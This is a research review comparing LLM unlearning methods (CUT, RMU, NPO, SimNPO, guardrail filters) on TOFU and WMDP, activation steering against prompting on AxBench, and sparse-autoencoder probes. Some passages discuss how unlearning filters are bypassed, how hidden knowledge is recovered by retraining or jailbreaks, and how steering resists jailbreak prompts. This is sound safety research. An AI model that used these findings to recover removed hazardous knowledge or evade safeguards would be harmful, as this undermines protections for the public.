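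**Representation methods** change a model's internal activations instead of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe one called CUT. It gives the original model a prompt describing it as a novice in a subject and another describing it as an expert, and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. The difference, $h$, points towards ignorance of the subject. Writing $M(x)$ for the activations at one layer of the model being trained, $M_0(x)$ for those of the original, and $c$ and $\alpha$ for constants, CUT minimizes

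$$\lVert M(x_f) - (M_0(x_f) + c\,h) \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \lVert M(x_r) - M_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

The first term pushes the model's activations on hazardous text $x_f$ towards those associated with ignorance, and the second keeps its activations on harmless text $x_r$ close to their original values. Most later comparisons include a similar method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), and credit it to the same work.

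### Two tests of forgetting

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU* to test unlearning when they knew exactly what a model had learned. They used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tested how well unlearning methods could remove what it had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

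Maini and colleagues mainly measure forgetting with the truth ratio, the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a reworded right answer. A model that retains information about an author's genre might assign a probability of 0.5 to the right answer and an average of 0.05 to the wrong ones, for a ratio of 0.1. A model without that information would have a ratio near 1. They run a statistical test for a difference between the truth ratios of the unlearned model and those of a model never trained on the forgotten authors. The test's p-value is called the "forget quality", and a high value means only that the test found no difference.

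A second score, model utility, combines nine measures of the knowledge the model should keep. It uses the harmonic mean so that one very low measure sharply lowers the whole score. If eight measures are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80 and the harmonic mean is 0.08.

Maini and colleagues tried four fine-tuning methods, and all of them failed. None reached a p-value of 0.05 when removing 1% of the data, so the unlearned models were still statistically distinguishable from a model never trained on that data. With larger forget sets, some methods achieved high forget quality but made the models unusable, and some of those models wrote gibberish.

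The WMDP benchmark tests how well a method removes dangerous knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues had experts write 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, but leave out the most sensitive material. A good method should lower accuracy towards 25%, the score expected from guessing, while preserving scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which grades conversation. On Zephyr-7B, the unlearning method CUT lowered biosecurity accuracy from 65.5% to 29.3% and cybersecurity accuracy from 42.9% to 24.9%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. However, scores on introductory virology and computer security, both legitimate subjects, fell sharply.

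### Prompts and filters instead of fine-tuning

Thaker and colleagues asked how much of this could be done without training. They used "guardrails", meaning instructions added to the prompt and filters that check the question or the answer. They assumed a user who can reach the model only through a company's interface and who asks ordinary questions without trying to break the guardrail.

The first test came from earlier work on making a model forget the *Harry Potter* books. A short instruction to answer without knowledge of the series halved the familiarity score of a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. With the instruction, a 13-billion-parameter model beat the smaller fine-tuned one, though that compares two different models. The instruction also reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%,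 which is worse than guessing, while 120 steps of fine-tuning left it at 55.7%. On this evidence, prompting was a poor substitute for fine-tuning on the smaller model.

On TOFU, an instruction in the prompt had no effect. Filtering the answers worked much better. The table gives the percentage of questions about forgotten authors that the system refused, followed by the percentage of questions about other authors that it answered correctly.

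| Filter | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked whether the text mentions a listed author | 95, 100 | 98, 100 | 92, 100 |
| Llama-2, asked the same | 83, 75 | 100, 10 | 93, 21 |
| Linear classifier trained on Llama-2's activations | 97, 99 | 99, 99 | 97, 93 |
| Search for the author's name | 100, 100 | 94, 100 | 92, 100 |

Llama-2 refused almost everything once the list had ten names. Training a linear classifier on its activations fixed this and needed only one graphics card. The classifier also avoids sending private text to an outside company, a step that would rule out GPT-4 for data such as a hospital's patient records.

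The name search does so well because Maini and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to include the author's full name in every question when they built the dataset. Thaker and colleagues say it easily outperforms the other filters, but that holds only for the smallest list; for the longer lists, the linear classifier refused more of the forbidden questions. Still, a benchmark that a name search nearly solves gives little evidence about a method's ability to find and remove knowledge. People in real data may appear under nicknames or in passages that never name them.

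WMDP was harder for guardrails because its questions are multiple-choice, and a one-letter answer contains no information a filter can use. Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. They asked a Llama-2 model whether a question was about biology or computer science, and if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If it wouldn't, they told the main model to give a random wrong answer. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for MT-Bench. SSD is an earlier unlearning method.

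| Method | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | Virology (MMLU) | Computer security (MMLU) | All MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 33.8 | 38.0 | 52.0 | 40.7 | 5.48 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 57.1 | 7.10 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 66.0 | 46.1 | 6.81 |
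| Filter on the question | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 48.2 | 64.0 | 56.6 | 6.48 |

The filter clearly beats SSD, but the comparison with RMU is mixed. On biosecurity, RMU removed 84% of the original model's advantage over guessing, compared with 42% for the filter. But the filter kept nearly all of the legitimate virology and computer security knowledge that RMU destroyed. The filter's ten-point lead over RMU on chemistry means little, because Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry, and RMU's score is the same as the original model's.

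Telling a model to answer wrongly is also an odd way to imitate ignorance. A model that obeyed perfectly would score 0%, and it would have to know the right answers to do that.

### A simpler fine-tuning method

Fan and colleagues kept the training but simplified NPO's loss by removing the comparison with the original model. NPO's loss depends only on how far an answer's probability has fallen relative to its starting value. If one answer starts at 0.9 and another at 0.01, a tenfold drop gives both the same loss, although the first is still much more likely, at 0.09. Fan and colleagues found that NPO did indeed do worse on answers the model had memorised strongly. It also did worse on shorter answers, with a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half.

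Their method, SimNPO, replaces the ratio with the probability itself, adjusted for the answer's length $|y|$ in tokens:

$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta / |y|}\right)$$

The table shows results for forgetting 10 of the 200 TOFU authors. The last column gives the overlap between the model's answers about the remaining authors and the correct answers, where 1 is a perfect match.

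| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap on remaining authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained without the 10 authors | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

SimNPO beats NPO in every column, but forget quality is a p-value, and at 0.79 NPO is already statistically indistinguishable from retraining. SimNPO's 0.99 is therefore weaker evidence of better forgetting than it looks. The difference in utility is 0.01.

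The last column matters more. Both methods made the model lose about half of what it knew about authors it was supposed to remember, though the utility score fell by only 0.04 or 0.05. With the linear classifier from the guardrail test as a filter, and the same number of authors to forget, the model answered 99% of such questions correctly. Thaker and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the original exactly. An exact match has an overlap of 1, and SimNPO's average overlap was 0.54, so at most 54% of its answers can have been exact matches. For a company that controls access to its model, the filter was much better at preserving the knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

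SimNPO's advantage over NPO was larger on MUSE, a benchmark based on real news and books. After unlearning a set of news articles, the SimNPO model scored 44.8 on questions about them, compared with 56.9 for NPO and 33.3 for a model retrained without the articles, so SimNPO still forgot too little. It also lost knowledge of other news, scoring 39.7 on those questions compared with 53.8 for the retrained model.

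### Does a filter unlearn anything?

A filter doesn't change a model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. Guardrails therefore don't protect a model that its developer releases publicly. They also don't meet the formal definition of unlearning, which requires the model itself to match one retrained without the data. Thaker and colleagues accept this and say that their filters would fail TOFU's statistical test. A filter can also leak information, since a chatbot that refuses questions about only twenty people reveals who is on its list.

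Thaker and colleagues reply that, for privacy, unlearning only makes sense when users have no access to the weights, because nobody can recall copies of a model already released with somebody's data in its training set. That is true of data found after a release, but a developer might also want to remove private or hazardous data before first releasing a model. A filter would then give no protection, but changing the weights might.

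Fine-tuning gives that protection only if it removes knowledge rather than hiding it. The losses for gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO depend only on the probabilities of the model's answers, so a network can lower them by suppressing an answer it still stores. CUT works on activations but updates only three layers, leaving the other weights unchanged.

Li and colleagues checked the unlearned model for hidden knowledge. Linear probes, linear classifiers trained on a model's activations, recovered the answers to WMDP questions only slightly more often than guessing would. An automated jailbreak also failed to extract answers, though this test covered only one biosecurity question and one cybersecurity question. These results suggest that CUT did more than teach the model to refuse.

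The evidence on other methods is less encouraging. Later researchers got the fine-tuned *Harry Potter* model to produce material from the books. Fan and colleagues report that brief further training on part of the forgotten data can restore forgotten information. In their test, it lowered the forget quality of both NPO and SimNPO, though SimNPO's fell more slowly. Some of that decline may come from the models learning those examples again. Still, the fact that fine-tuning changes a model's weights doesn't show that it erased knowledge.

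The guardrail results suggest a weakness in the benchmarks. Most unlearning tests measure only a model's output, so a filter can score well while all the knowledge remains in the model. Thaker and colleagues recommend that anyone who thinks fine-tuning is better should use tests that examine the weights. For a service that people reach only through an interface, a simple filter may be the better choice, at least against users who don't try to get around it.

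### Guardrails in later comparisons

Researchers now often include guardrails among their baselines. *GUARD* (2025) lists output filtering and prompting as "training-free" methods alongside gradient ascent and NPO. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) compares its method with NPO, SimNPO, RMU, prompting and filtering, and covers TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

Some newer comparisons address weaknesses in earlier ones. *ICCU* (2026) tests guardrails when requests to forget keep arriving, the setting in which the Llama-2 filter failed. At each stage, the filter has to block the content covered by every request so far. On TOFU, the filter also classifies the user's question instead of the model's answer.

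*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) includes the prompting baseline, but its WMDP results aren't comparable with those from Li and colleagues' set-up. The original training text was not publicly available, so the experiment applied unlearning directly to the test questions and answers. Li and colleagues had deliberately avoided this because they wanted methods that remove a whole area of knowledge, including facts the method never saw.

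*Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a stricter rule for choosing settings. It tunes every method it compares, considers only versions that keep at least 95% of the original model's utility, and picks the one that forgets best. This prevents a method from scoring well by badly damaging the model. In the TOFU results above, the cut-off would be a utility of about 0.59, which SimNPO would narrowly miss and NPO would also miss.

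*Confess What You Know* (2026) distinguishes synthetic benchmarks such as TOFU from those about real people. Researchers know exactly which facts they added in a synthetic test, but they often lack the original training data about real people. One way round this is to have the model write out the information it has about a person and use that text as the forget set. The fact that a name search nearly solves TOFU does not show that it would work for real people.

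*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) comes closest to the comparison needed after the guardrail results. It applies six methods, some based on prompts and some on fine-tuning, to one model trained on TOFU. It scores them all on ordinary questions, then uses adversarial prompts on both kinds of method to check whether the information is still recoverable. The guardrail test did not include such attempts to get around a filter.

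## Prompting against steering methods in language models

CUT, the unlearning method described above, trains a model until its activations on hazardous text move in a chosen direction. Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding the same vector at every token, and leaves the weights alone. Interpretability researchers hoped this would be an understandable way to control a model that takes little compute, but prompting is an obvious alternative. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on a large scale, and prompting worked much better.

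### Where the vector comes from

Let $h_i$ be the activations at token $i$ in one layer, a list of a few thousand numbers. Steering replaces them with

$$h_i + \alpha w$$

where $w$ is a direction that stands for some concept and $\alpha$ is the strength. The plainest way to find $w$ is difference-in-means. Run the model on texts that express the concept and on texts that don't, and subtract the average activations:

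$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|} \sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|} \sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

Here $H^+$ holds the activations from the first set of texts and $H^-$ those from the second. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (4, 1) on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge and (1, 1) on other texts. The difference is (3, 0), which becomes (1, 0) after rescaling to length 1. With a strength of 4, steering turns activations of (2, 5) into (6, 5). The same vector can also detect the concept. Multiplying (2, 5) by (1, 0) entry by entry and adding the results gives 2, and a higher number suggests the text is more likely to be about the bridge.

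A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary of directions without labelled texts, so nobody knows in advance what a direction stands for. A language model reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and writes a short description of it. Someone who wants to steer towards a concept finds a matching description and adds the direction it describes to the model's activations, so the result depends on the description being right.

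### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues tested two layers each of Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, open chat models from Google. For each layer they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE directions, usually called features, with automatically generated descriptions. Every concept therefore had an SAE feature that supposedly matched it, whereas a user's own concepts might not.

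Methods that learn from examples used 144 per concept, half containing the concept and half not. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses that contained the concept. Each steered model then answered ten everyday instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. Wu, Arora and colleagues used five of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and reported the score on the other five.

GPT-4o mini also judged the answers. It gave 0, 1 or 2 for how well the answer included the concept ($c$), how well it related to the instruction ($r$) and how fluent it was ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

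$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

One instruction asked for an explanation of natural selection, and the concept to include was positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The prompted model compared evolution to an artist at work and got ratings of 1, 2 and 2, for a score of 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. A model steered with an SAE feature described natural selection as a successful event with enthusiastic participants. Its ratings were 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. A third model, steered too weakly, explained the topic without the cheerful mood and got 0, 2 and 1. Its score is 0 because $1/c$ grows without limit as the concept rating $c$ approaches 0, although the ordinary average of its ratings is 1.

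The table shows the average over the four layers. LoRA and LoReFT are light forms of fine-tuning. LoRA trains a small addition to the weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
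| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Bag of words | not possible | 0.914 |

The lowest score above zero is 1, from three ratings of 1. The SAE-steered answers averaged 0.165, so at most 17% of them had no zero among their three ratings. For prompting, the share was between 45% and 89%.

Prompting's lead also grew with model size. Prompting scored about 0.7 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while LoRA got slightly worse. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote a detailed instruction, sometimes with examples, to put before the user's question.

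The paper's subtitle claims that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Prompting, fine-tuning and difference-in-means did, but steering with the direction from a linear probe, also a very simple baseline, did worse than SAEs. Difference-in-means beat the SAE feature on only 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. Both did so much worse than prompting that which of the two is better matters little to anyone who wants to control a model.

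In detection, by contrast, difference-in-means was the best method, and a bag-of-words classifier, which doesn't use the model's internals, came close. Wu, Arora and colleagues say that the bag of words takes advantage of statistical quirks in text written by a language model. The supervised methods could learn the same quirks from their training examples, but the SAEs were not trained on those examples.

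Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature raised its detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. The linear probe was also excellent at detection but very poor at steering, so a direction that is good for detecting a concept is evidently not always good for steering toward it.

Wu, Arora and colleagues also propose their own method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction per concept and trains it both to detect the concept and to make responses containing it more likely. ReFT-r1 easily beat the other single-direction methods, but this result calls for some caution because the same researchers designed the benchmark. That concern doesn't undermine the result for prompting, which beat ReFT-r1 on all four layers.

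The other problem is the labels. Wu, Arora and colleagues write that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to pick out individual words and miss abstract ideas, and they blame the SAEs' poor scores at least partly on this. If a description is wrong, the benchmark scores the feature on a concept it never represented. A low score therefore can't show whether the feature or its label failed.

### Choosing features by what they do

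*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. They usually describe a feature based on the texts that activate it, but those descriptions don't show what amplifying the feature does.

Their test starts by multiplying a feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into scores for each token. The 20 highest-scoring tokens show which words the feature should promote. The model then reads a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified. If the best-placed of the 20 tokens has rank $k$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, and probability $p$, then

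$$P = \left(1 - \frac{k}{|V|}\right) p$$

and the feature's output score is $P$ with the amplification minus $P$ without it. A feature for "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Another feature activates on the word "primary" and had an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it made the model write "school" over and over, as if it were finishing the phrase "primary school". Most features either respond to particular words in the input or promote particular words in the output, and few do both. This would explain why choosing good detectors didn't help steering in AxBench.

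Arad and colleagues then re-tested the SAE features from AxBench on the 9B model, leaving out those with low output scores. They copied the scores in the last three rows from AxBench for comparison.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, re-run without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
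| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but much of it appeared before any filtering. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain over the AxBench figure came from rerunning the experiment. They suggest that their instructions were different or that the judge was unstable. Their judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was a different model from the one used in AxBench.

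The order of averaging probably mattered too. AxBench scores each answer and then averages the scores. Arad and colleagues average each rating over a concept's five test answers and then take the harmonic mean. If one answer gets 0 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another gets 2, 0 and 2, both score 0 in AxBench, and so does their average. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first never lowers the score, and it raises it most when the answers contain many zeros, as the SAE-steered ones do.

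The filter also removes concepts. In a sample from all layers of the two models, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features. Filtered SAEs can't steer toward a concept that has no feature above the threshold, while the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 cover all 500 concepts. Arad and colleagues report that filtered SAEs reach 90.7% of the best comparable method's score at layer 20. That figure matches a comparison with LoRA, but filtered SAEs reach only 87% of ReFT-r1's score.

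Still, the filter works within their own experiment, where the judge and scoring rule stay the same. It raised the SAE score by 0.25 at layer 20 and by 0.08 at layer 31. In a related test, dropping equally large random sets of features brought no significant gain.

Later work supports the idea that some features are much better for steering than others. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour are not the most effective for steering. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found that the geometry of an SAE's directions, which can be computed without running the model, partly predicts how strongly a feature needs to be amplified. On Qwen3-8B, the geometry predicted only whether a feature would work at all.

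### New labels for old features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead labelled SAE features with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, where users tag their own posts. They measured how often each feature was active in each post and matched the feature to the tag it predicted best. They kept only tags with at least 50 posts, removed features with low output scores, and took the 50 best matches. A feature might be labelled "baseball", whereas Neuronpedia would have described it in a sentence.

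On several forums, the relabelled features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA reference. Prompting still did better, and its own score rose with the new labels, probably because "baseball" is easier for a model to follow than "statements about the nature and condition of entities". Jørgensen and Hansen didn't re-run LoRA or difference-in-means, which might also have improved with the new labels, so the apparent tie compares SAE steering on easy concepts with LoRA on hard ones. The LoRA reference score is also only a little over half of prompting's on the 9B model.

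As a control, they steered in the same way with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels, and got scores largely consistent with AxBench's low ones. The choice of features and labels therefore accounts for most of the improvement. They tuned their procedure on layer 32 and seven of the forums, and tested it on layer 17 and the other four forums.

Feature selection seems to matter as well as labelling, because Jørgensen and Hansen's chosen features still steered better than random ones when given their original Neuronpedia labels. Removing the output score made only a modest difference, so the filter that Arad and colleagues proposed may partly duplicate the effect of a good match with a tag. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well on Llama-3.1-8B, where they used a different set of SAEs.

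The three studies differ in so many ways that nobody should compare their scores directly.

| | AxBench | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 model and layers | 2B (10, 20), 9B (20, 31) | 9B (20, 31) | 9B (17, 32) |
| Concepts | 500 automatic labels per layer | The same, minus filtered features | Best-matching Stack Exchange tags |
| Choice of strength | Per concept, on 5 instructions | Per concept, on 5 instructions | Per feature, by cross-validation on 20 instructions |
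| Judge | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini (the paper names both) |
| Harmonic mean | For each answer | For each concept's average ratings | For each answer |

Jørgensen and Hansen also incorrectly say that AxBench differed by using a single steering strength for all features. Wu, Arora and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for every concept. The newer study did have twice as many instructions for choosing it, 20 instead of 10, which makes the choice less noisy.

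### Steering methods that catch up

Prompting kept its lead over SAEs, but another kind of steering came closer to matching it. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), including some of the AxBench team, introduced a training objective called RePS, which uses pairs of responses to the same instruction, one with the target concept and one without. It trains a steering vector so that adding the vector to the model's activations makes the response with the concept the more likely of the two, and removing the vector's direction makes the ordinary response more likely. They claim to have narrowed the gap with prompting, but not to have closed it.

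Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from what a prompt does inside the model. They ran a model on the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed some tokens a lot and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. Their method, PSR, lets the strength depend on the token:

$$h_i + \alpha \, \max(0, \; h_i \cdot u + b) \, w$$

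Training sets the vectors $u$ and $w$ and the constant $b$. The best version trains them at every layer to reproduce the activations that the prompt would have caused. The table gives AxBench scores at layer 20. HyperSteer trains a second network to produce the steering edit from a written instruction.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
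| RePS, single vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| RePS with LoReFT | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

HyperSteer and PSR score above prompting on both models. PSR's advantage comes from including the concept more fully, and on the smaller model its answers became noticeably less relevant to the question. The prompting scores still come from the original AxBench paper. Researchers have spent more than a year designing steering methods to score well on the benchmark, but nobody in this comparison has improved the prompts, so the prompting baseline may now need better tuning.

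The result is also weaker outside AxBench. On instructions about format, such as how many sections to write, Gemma-2 9B followed 72% with Heyman and Vandeputte's best steering method and 86% with prompting. Steering did slightly better than prompting on Gemma-2 2B, better by a wider margin on Mistral-7B, and worse on Phi-3-mini. The best version of the steering method varied by model. Combining steering and prompting worked better than either alone. Adding a single-layer version of PSR to the prompt raised the share of instructions followed on all four models, for example from 62% to 86% on Mistral-7B, though the text became somewhat less coherent.

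*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a very simple trained method, a learned shift in the activations, steers nearly as well as LoRA on the 500 AxBench concepts for Gemma-2 2B.

### Is prompting a fair rival?

For someone who just wants a model to mention baseball, a prompt is the better choice. Chat models are already trained to follow instructions, a prompt takes almost no effort, and it works better than an SAE. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison can seem unfair because AxBench tests the same ability that chat models are trained for, but that doesn't matter to someone who only needs the result.

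The objection is stronger when someone other than the developer can write part of the prompt. For example, a user might get a company's chatbot to discuss a subject it was instructed to avoid. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested suppressing concepts as well as adding them, and report that models steered with RePS withstood jailbreak prompts that defeated written instructions. AxBench's main score doesn't measure this kind of robustness, which could justify steering even where prompting scores higher.

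Steering can also test an explanation of a feature. If a feature is correctly labeled as representing China, amplifying it should make the model talk about China. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a model steered this way recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall when asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The judge gave the answer 2 for the concept and 0 for relevance, so its overall score was 0. The result is useless as control but good evidence that the label is right. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering controlled damage and think it is more valuable for research than for products.

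For testing labels, the concept rating alone is a better measure than the harmonic mean. On that rating, the relabelled features mostly closed the gap with prompting. But the rating has faults. The language-model judge gave the concept 0 when a feature labelled "spain" made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and when one labelled "ornithology" produced a biography that turned Walt Disney into a bird. In a small trial with Danish students, Jørgensen and Hansen found signs that people rate some of these answers more generously than the judge does, but no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another.

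## Sparse autoencoders against linear probes and random features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did badly at steering in AxBench, but most researchers who train them mainly want to find out what a model represents. Two kinds of simple baseline test whether SAEs are good for this. One is a linear probe trained on labelled examples, which is compared with the SAE at detecting a given concept. The other is a copy of the SAE with random parts, which shows how much of the SAE's score comes from training.

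### What a sparse autoencoder learns

A language model probably uses many more concepts than it has activations in any one layer. According to the superposition hypothesis, it copes by giving each concept its own direction. Most concepts are absent from any given text, so the directions can overlap without much confusion. An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a list of activations $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

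$$z = f(W^{\text{enc}} x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}} z + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. The function $f$ makes most of the strengths zero, and its simplest version does this by replacing negative numbers with 0. Each column of $W^{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so $\hat{x}$ is a sum of the directions of the active features. One typical SAE for Gemma-2 2B turns 2,304 activations into 73,728 feature strengths.

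The standard loss, averaged over many tokens, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant $\lambda$, which pushes the SAE to use few features. Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Strengths of 3, 4 and 0 reconstruct the activations exactly, and so do strengths of 0, 0 and 5. The penalty is $7\lambda$ for the first and $5\lambda$ for the second, so the single-feature solution has the lower loss.

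Newer designs limit the number of active features in other ways. TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each token, BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

If the features matched the model's own concepts, researchers could read through them for signs of deception, including kinds nobody had thought to test for. Some hoped for a complete list, which would let them check everything a model represents. But the loss only rewards accurate reconstructions that use few features, and nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare the features with. Researchers therefore have to judge SAEs by what people can do with them.

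### Probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tests SAEs by probing on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a text mentions a living room. The ordinary approach trains a classifier on the model's activations at the last token. The SAE version trains it on only $k$ SAE features, the ones whose average strength differs most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The paper mostly uses $k$ = 16 and $k$ = 128.

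Researchers expected SAEs to help in difficult conditions, such as when there are few training examples. A classifier that uses thousands of activations may then fit accidental patterns, while one that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to.

The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on a compressed version of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Kantamneni and colleagues tried ten settings for each. To test whether SAE probes added anything, they simulated a practitioner who trains every available method on a task and keeps the one with the best validation AUROC. They ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the options and compared the test scores.

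Adding an option can lower the test score under this procedure. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.89 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner picks the SAE probe for its higher validation score and gets a test score 0.02 lower than with logistic regression. The procedure therefore credits SAEs only for advantages that carry over to new data, unlike a comparison of the best test scores.

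With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The four difficult conditions did not help the SAEs:

- **Scarce data.** Kantamneni and colleagues varied the training set from 2 to 1,024 examples. Adding SAE probes brought no average improvement at any size.
- **Unbalanced classes.** The share of "yes" examples ranged from 5% to 95%, again with no average improvement.
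- **Wrong labels.** They flipped up to half of the training labels. Validation scores are unreliable in this case, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better on average.
- **Changed inputs.** On eight tasks, they altered the test examples, for instance by translating them. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

They traced one failure to a single feature that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 when they translated the prompts into French. The feature was more active on the English phrase than on its translation into any of 15 other languages, and it was not active at all on the French one. They also asked a language model to rank the features by relevance and dropped the ones that looked spurious. This raised the score on changed inputs by 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks, much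 less than it had fallen when the inputs changed.

The set-up had biases in both directions. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments on layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B because the baselines did best there. SAE probes might do best at another layer, so a fairer test would use validation data to choose a layer for each method. But they also chose which SAEs to use by average test score, which slightly favours the SAEs. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. They also compared eight SAE designs published over about 14 months and found a slight upward trend in probing scores that was not statistically significant.

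### Simple substitutes for the extra benefits

One clear advantage of an SAE probe over an ordinary one is that people can look up descriptions of its features and perhaps learn something about the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found examples of this, then checked whether logistic regression would have led them to the same discoveries.

One task was to tell text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A feature that was mostly active on full stops reached an AUROC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about style. The ordinary logistic regression probe, when run over 2.8 million tokens of general text, responded most strongly to punctuation, which suggests it had the same flaw.

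On CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature often conflicted with the labels and was usually right. Logistic regression picked out mislabelled sentences too. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models relabel 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote contradicted 25% of the original labels. On the sentences with contradicted labels, however, the single feature was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 features, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. This is the best result for SAEs in the study, but it relies on language models as judges of grammar, and native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

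Feature descriptions are sometimes wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

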